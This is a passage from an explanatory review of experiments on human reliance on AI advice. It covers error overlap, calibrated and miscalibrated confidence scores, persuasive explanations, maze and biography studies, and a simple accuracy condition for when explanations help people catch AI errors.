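The paper also defines the excess joint error, which is the share of cases where the person and the AI both fail minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The AI fails on 19% of questions and each person fails on 25%, so the expected share is 4.75%. Ana and the AI fail together on 4.75% of questions, so their excess is zero. Ben and the AI fail together on 7.55%, an excess of 2.8 percentage points. A larger excess leaves fewer AI errors that the person could correct, whatever the screen shows.

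Overlap can be severe. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the AI was right on 68.9% of all items, and the AI was wrong and people were right on only another 8.9%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have reached just 77.8%. Overlap may also help explain the flat accuracy on the income task and the small benefit of AI help on book reviews.

People may also misjudge how much the AI adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own information with the AI's. If both rest on the same facts, the AI's agreement is weak evidence, and a person who treats it as an independent opinion will give it too much weight. In the model, the AI's skill and this overlap together determine whether the person alone, the AI alone or the two together perform best, so a more accurate AI is not always more useful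 to the person.

### The quality of the score

The example assumes that the score separates questions the AI usually gets right from those it often gets wrong, which calibration doesn't guarantee. An AI that gave every answer a confidence score of 81% would be perfectly calibrated here, but the score would be no more useful than a statement of its overall accuracy.

A confidence score that is unrelated to whether the AI is right can lower accuracy. Suppose the AI still labels 60 answers "high" and 40 "low", but is right on 81% of each group. If Ana follows the AI on the first 60 questions and decides alone on the rest, she gets 48.6 + 30 = 78.6 right on average. That is 2.4 fewer than the 81 she would get by always following the AI, whereas the informative score gained her six. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem because their model's confidence was distributed in much the same way over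 its right and wrong answers. When they used it to choose between the AI's answers and people's, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues examined how misleading confidence affects people. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each AI answer came with a confidence level of high, medium or low. On the eight puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On the seven where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, accuracy rose by 2 points.

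Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated and the second miscalibrated. But even an AI with calibrated scores will sometimes be wrong with high confidence, so they are comparing cases where one AI's labels happened to help with cases where they happened to mislead. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. A direct test would randomly assign people to calibrated or miscalibrated scores and keep the puzzles and advice the same.

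### What an explanation must do

An explanation can help even someone who is less accurate than the AI, because that person only has to notice which predictions are wrong. Suppose people start from the AI's answer and sometimes reject it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong predictions that people reject, and *f* the share of right predictions that they reject. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so people's accuracy is

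a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than *a* only if

c/f > a/(1 − a).

The ratio of right to wrong predictions, a/(1 − a), is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for the low-confidence questions and 0.95/0.05, or 19, for the high-confidence ones. An explanation that makes people only slightly more likely to reject wrong predictions than right ones will therefore cause more errors than it prevents where the AI is usually right.

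The same rule applies when people decide alone. On the low-confidence questions, Ana in effect rejects 75% of the wrong predictions and 25% of the right ones, a ratio of 3. Ben in effect rejects 55% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.2.

Suppose an explanation leads people to reject half of the wrong predictions and a fifth of the right ones, a ratio of 2.5. The table compares the possible strategies.

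| Strategy | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follow the AI on everything | 81 |
| Use the explanation on every question | 74.3 |
| Use the explanation on low-confidence questions only | 84.2 |
| Ana decides alone on low-confidence questions | 87 |
| Ben decides alone on low-confidence questions | 79 |

Showing this explanation everywhere loses almost seven right answers, but combining it with the score gains about three. Ben does best with both displays, and Ana with the score alone. The adaptive explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested were based on similar logic, but the AI was right on 72% of their low-confidence reviews, so the ratio had to exceed about 2.6.

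In the vehicle experiment, the explanatory charts raised the ratio mainly by making students less likely to reject right advice. The adviser was right 75% of the time, so the ratio had to exceed 3. Without the charts or a score, students rejected 72% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice, a ratio of 4.8. With the charts, they rejected 73% and 9%, a ratio of about 8.

### Persuasive explanations

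An explanation that simply persuades people lowers *c* as well as *f*. Accuracy can rise or fall as a result.

Marusich and colleagues showed separate groups the prediction alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. They expected more persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = .44).

Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance. The increase with somewhat persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and reliance seemed to level off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated wording less convincing. That wording also slowed their answers, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

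Explanations seemed to increase reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, but that doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. If reliance on both rises by five points and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by two points. Only 80 participants saw each display, and each judged 20 cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a two-point change in accuracy in either direction. It is better evidence that persuasive wording fails to help than that it does harm.

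### Questions with more than two answers

When a question has several possible answers, rejecting a wrong one doesn't supply the right one. If people who reject a wrong prediction then find the right answer with probability *r*, the condition becomes

cr/f > a/(1 − a).

If they find it half the time, *c*/*f* must double, from 1.5 to 3 for the low-confidence questions and from 19 to 38 for the high-confidence ones.

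Even with a perfect explanation, people depend on their own skill when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right on 10% of them, with explanations that always show whether it is right. People would follow the AI when it is right and classify the other images themselves. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, while someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach only 55%.

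*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports how often people replaced a wrong prediction with the right answer (*cr*), so the condition can be applied to real data. Besides the experiment with law-school questions, the researchers gave 100 students ten visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and students chose the missing panel from eight options. The AI was right on 60% of the items in both experiments, so the ratio had to exceed 1.5 for people to outperform it.

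| Shown with the prediction | cr/f on law-school questions | cr/f on visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | not reported |
| Probabilities | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Explanation by a language model | 4.40 | 1.03 |
| Expert explanation | 1.14 | not tested |

The language model's explanations helped most on the law-school questions. Probabilities helped most on the visual puzzles, but no display there differed significantly from any other. Students were right on 24.6% of the puzzles alone and on between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's help. The paper concludes that designers should match the display to the task, although only the law-school result was statistically significant.

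The researchers suggest that written explanations are hard to translate into shapes, whereas law-school questions are already in words. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles, while a different model trained on such puzzles supplied the probabilities. That model often spread its probabilities over several answers, whereas GPT-5 often gave its wrong answers to the law-school questions probabilities near 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

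The visual puzzles also show how the strategy from the 100-question example would have worked on real data. The researchers calculated the results of a rule that accepts the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities are far enough apart and otherwise keeps the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule would have rejected only 5% of the AI's correct predictions, while the students rejected 24%. However, the researchers calculated these figures afterwards from answers to just ten puzzles, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

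### The cost of checking

People won't benefit from an explanation they don't check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward for a right answer. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

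In five experiments, 731 people decided which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route to it, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

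The paper reports differences in overreliance as statistical model estimates that appear to be logarithms of odds ratios. If so, the table shows how many times higher the odds of following a wrong suggestion were in the first condition than in the second.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No route vs highlighted route | Small | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| No route vs highlighted route | Medium | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
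| No route vs highlighted route | Large | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| No route vs highlighted route, with bonus payments | Large | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |
| Written turns vs highlighted route | Medium | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
| Written turns vs highlighted route | Large | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per right answer | Large | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance on the AI in large mazes, and the result held up in a separate experiment with bonuses. The written route was no better than showing no route, and following a list of turns is much more work than looking for a line that crosses a wall. People were also more careful when a right answer earned them more.

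In the last experiment, people chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with the route shown as well. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, so they seem to have valued saving effort.

The evidence that explanations help more on harder mazes is weaker than Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the highlighted route made no difference on small mazes, but the interval for that effect is wide enough to include the full effect seen on large ones. They didn't test whether the two effects differed. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the ratio of the two effects at about 4.8, with a range from about 0.6 to 41, so the data don't establish a difference.

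The comparison of written and highlighted routes has a different weakness. The researchers recruited the written-route group later and compared it with people from the first experiment, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The researchers also made two displays that revealed errors even more plainly, one in which the highlighting stopped at the wall and one in which it turned blue after the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue highlighting followed any of the three wrong suggestions. But an AI that could mark where its route went wrong would already have detected that its answer was unreliable, so it could look for another route. The result shows that people reject an answer once they know it is wrong, which is much easier than spotting an error with most explanations.

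### Why checkable explanations work

A highlighted route works well because it can bring *f* close to zero. People who see an unbroken line from the start to the exit know that the answer is right, so they have no reason to reject it. The ratio *c*/*f* can then exceed the 19 needed for high-confidence predictions. An explanation that offers only hints is unlikely to raise the ratio that high.

Checking may still work in only one direction. Fok and Weld point out that a valid route proves that an exit can be reached, but a faulty route doesn't prove that it can't. A person who spots the fault still has to solve the maze. A single route is also little help for finding the closest exit, because that requires comparing the route with routes to the other exits.

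Fok and Weld also expected an incomplete explanation to help if it left little to check, as when it highlights 90% of a route. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance in experiments on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and correcting mistakes in short texts (210 people).

It is less clear how many ordinary tasks allow such easy checking. Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both early because any effect seemed small. They suspect that even the five-paragraph passages were too easy to skim for highlighting to save much effort. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few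 ways to produce explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task.

To support their claim that checking matters, Fok and Weld compared 29 results from different studies and judged whether each explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The five explanations that did all led to complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not lead to it, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. The pattern is striking, but the same researchers judged the explanations and summarised the results, and the five successes also involved different tasks from most of the failures.

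### Laborious tasks and ambiguous ones

Explanations may work differently in the many decisions that are hard because several answers look plausible than in a maze, which can take a long time to solve but has one clear answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read a short biography and identify the person's profession as teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. About half of the participants saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw the words that had counted most for and against it.

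The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. On the easiest of the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, about 92% of people chose the same profession. On the hardest, about 47% did. Highlighting reduced overreliance on the easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and highlighting may have increased overreliance on the hardest ones. The researchers had expected highlighting to make no difference on easy cases.

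This result and the maze result both fit the idea that an explanation must make errors easy to spot to be useful, even though the two seem to conflict. A route through a wall is visibly wrong however large the maze is. A highlighted word such as "patients" fits a physician, a surgeon or a psychologist, so it helps readers spot an error only if they can already tell which profession is right. Highlighting may therefore help least with ambiguous decisions, which are the ones people most need help with.

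The biography study provides only half of the evidence needed to judge whether highlighting improves decisions, because the researchers analysed how often people accepted wrong predictions (1 − *c*) but not how often they rejected right ones (*f*). They also chose AI errors that most people in a pilot study had not made themselves. If people and the AI had shared more errors, fewer of the AI's errors would have been easy to spot.

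### What researchers have varied

The evidence is strongest for features that researchers varied within one experiment.

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Relative skill of person and AI | Mainly comparisons between studies |
| Error overlap | Measurements after the fact, with no experiment that varied it deliberately |
| Quality of the score | Differences between puzzles within one experiment |
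| Size of the task | Varied within the maze experiments |
| Effort of checking the explanation | Varied in the mazes, but partly with groups recruited separately |
| Reward for a right answer | Varied within one maze experiment |
| Ambiguity of the case | Varied within the biography experiment |
| Persuasiveness of the explanation | Varied within one experiment |
| Visual or verbal task | Comparison of two experiments that used different models |
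| Feedback on right answers | Comparisons between studies |

Even the best of these experiments tested only one display. The maze and biography experiments tested explanations, and Fregosi and colleagues tested confidence scores. The robot experiment tested both, giving separate groups a score or an explanation, and it also varied the robot's reliability. But its reliable robot never made a mistake, so people working with that robot had no errors to catch with either display.

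The arithmetic suggests that a score should help more when people are good at the cases the AI finds hard, and that an explanation should help more when people can easily check the AI's answer for errors. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to small or large mazes and showing them a calibrated score, a highlighted route, both or neither. The AI's errors would be the same for each display.
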